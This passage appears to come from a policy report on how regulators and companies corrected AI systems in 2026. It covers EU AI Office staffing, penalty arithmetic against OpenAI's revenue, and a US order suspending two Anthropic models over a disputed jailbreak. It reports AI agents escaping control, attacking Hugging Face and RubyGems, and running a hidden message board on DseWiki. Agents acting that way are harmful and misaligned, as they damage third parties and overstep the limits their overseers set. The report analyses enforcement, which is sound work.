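Recruitment has been difficult. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* blames the EU's rigid pay scales, which compete badly with AI companies' salaries, and suggests the work will probably take more than 150 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, one of the groups behind November's open letter, recommends at least 160 by 2030.

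Suppose half of the 36 staff evaluate models and the rest read documents, answer complaints and prepare cases. If each evaluation takes six people three months, the unit can complete 12 a year. That might cover one model from each leading developer, but not every major update. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, and both can help the Office. The Office can also hire outside evaluators, although many of the best already work with those developers.

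### How much the penalties would hurt

In September, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. OpenAI has not confirmed the figure. If it is right, the company takes in about $190 million a day. The table compares the main penalties with this daily revenue.

| Penalty | How it is counted | Amount | Time OpenAI takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
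| EU AI Act | 3% of $70 billion | $2.1 billion | 11 days |
| California's Unfair Competition Law, at $2,500 per violation | 80 losses of control | $200,000 | 90 seconds |
| | 700 agents | $1.75 million | 13 minutes |
| | 17,600 actions against Hugging Face | $44 million | 5½ hours |
| California's SB 53 | One violation at the maximum of $1 million | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| Schatz and Warner's bill | One violation lasting a year, at $250,000 a day | $91 million | 11 hours |

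The AI Act figure is an upper estimate because the Act uses turnover in the previous financial year, which for a company growing this fast would be well below its current annual rate. The Schatz–Warner penalty is only a proposal, and as of 8 October the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on it, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

California's penalty depends almost entirely on what a court counts as a violation. The penalty would be trivial if the court counted losses of control. But the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, and courts can count deceptive messages separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 misleading communications about its pelvic mesh products. It is hard to predict whether OpenAI's statements about its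 testing could lead to a penalty anywhere near that size. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and that amount has no fixed limit.

A company will discount a fine it may never have to pay. Suppose delaying a model for two weeks to test it properly costs OpenAI $270 million, a tenth of its revenue for the period. A possible fine of $2.1 billion makes the delay worthwhile only if skipping the tests raises the chance of being fined by more than about 13 percentage points. A developer that has watched the first four months of enforcement might well expect a smaller increase.

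Losing a market can cost far more than a fine. If a share e of a company's revenue comes from Europe, being shut out of Europe costs more than a 3 per cent fine after

0.03 × 365 ÷ e ≈ 11 ÷ e days

If e is 20 per cent, that takes 55 days, however large the company is. The threat is therefore powerful, but the Commission may hesitate to use it because European customers would lose the model.

### What changed conduct in 2026

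Fines did not directly change how OpenAI or Anthropic behaved in 2026, because neither had received one under the AI Act. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* confirms that the Commission had imposed no sanctions by early December. No court had ruled on California's claims, and OpenAI had paused some of its training before the state sued. The companies may still have acted partly because they expected lawsuits and fines.

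On 12 June 2026, the US government issued Anthropic an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. This is the clearest case in 2026 of an outsider stopping a model, and it took only hours. But the order restricted who could use the models and did not improve how they behaved.

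The timing of the other changes fits publicity better than penalties. OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, four weeks after the public learned of its role in the Hugging Face attack and six days before the AI Office's first formal requests. On 12 September, the day after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI said it would do the same.

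The DseWiki case is a rough comparison. OpenAI apparently found and dealt with its agents' message board there in June, when nobody outside the company knew whose agents they were. It announced no wider pause at the time, and agents attacked Hugging Face 18 days after the apparent discovery. The wider pause came only after a public scandal.

This is weak evidence that publicity made OpenAI pause. The Hugging Face attack was much more serious than the spam on DseWiki, so OpenAI might have paused even if nobody had found out. Its executives could also have been worried about customers, investors or new laws. And OpenAI stopped a training run in September after discovering a fault itself, which suggests that its own concern about the risks also influenced it.

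The replies the Commission received in November could help settle the question, because it had asked both companies what they had changed. A regulator could then compare measures of conduct before and after each event, such as how often agents escaped per thousand hours of testing and how long the company took to warn victims. Statements about new safeguards are much weaker evidence, because a company under investigation has a strong incentive to make them.

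If outside correction depends on publicity, it will be uneven. A dramatic hack attracts reporters, but a hiring agent that quietly rejects older applicants may not. In Dagens PS, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns the Commission not to spend all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. Regulators could make up for uneven publicity by investigating harms that nobody has written about, but they have so few staff that they will be tempted to choose cases already in the news.

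### Stopping too much

The US order against Anthropic also shows how a fast correction can go too far. The government ordered a suspension for foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too. Stan (2026) reports in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that this happened three days after launch because of a disputed jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards).

Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specifics about its concern. The company reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which had found a few minor, known software flaws, and says other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It objected to withdrawing, over a narrow flaw, a product used by hundreds of millions of people. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* quotes the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, replying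 that "some things are simply more important than revenue cycles".

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had an obvious interest in downplaying the flaw. The government may have had secret evidence, but it had also recently fallen out with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Without written reasons, outsiders could not tell whether the order was about security or the quarrel. Days earlier, Anthropic had called for a government power to block models with unacceptable risks, so it objected more to how the government had acted than to the power itself.

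People abroad had even less chance to object. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports that Virkkunen responded by calling Europe a trusted partner and asking for cooperation on powerful models. Regulators elsewhere can write their own rules for a model, but they cannot keep it available if the developer's government orders it shut off.

An overseer need not wait for proof before acting. Suppose a suspected flaw has a 5 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in harm, and suspending the model would prevent all of it. The expected harm is $50 million, so if customers lose $10 million for each day without the model, a suspension is worthwhile as long as it lasts less than five days. Weak evidence can therefore justify a short suspension but not a long one. An emergency order could expire after a few days unless the government gave written reasons and persuaded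 a judge to extend it. That would let officials act quickly and limit the harm when they were wrong.

Victims and security departments can also overcorrect. When RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days, it kept out every honest newcomer. It had little choice, because it could not tell the agents from ordinary users. A security department that knows which agent is at fault can stop that one and leave the others working, so giving agents separate identities makes a shutdown faster and less disruptive.
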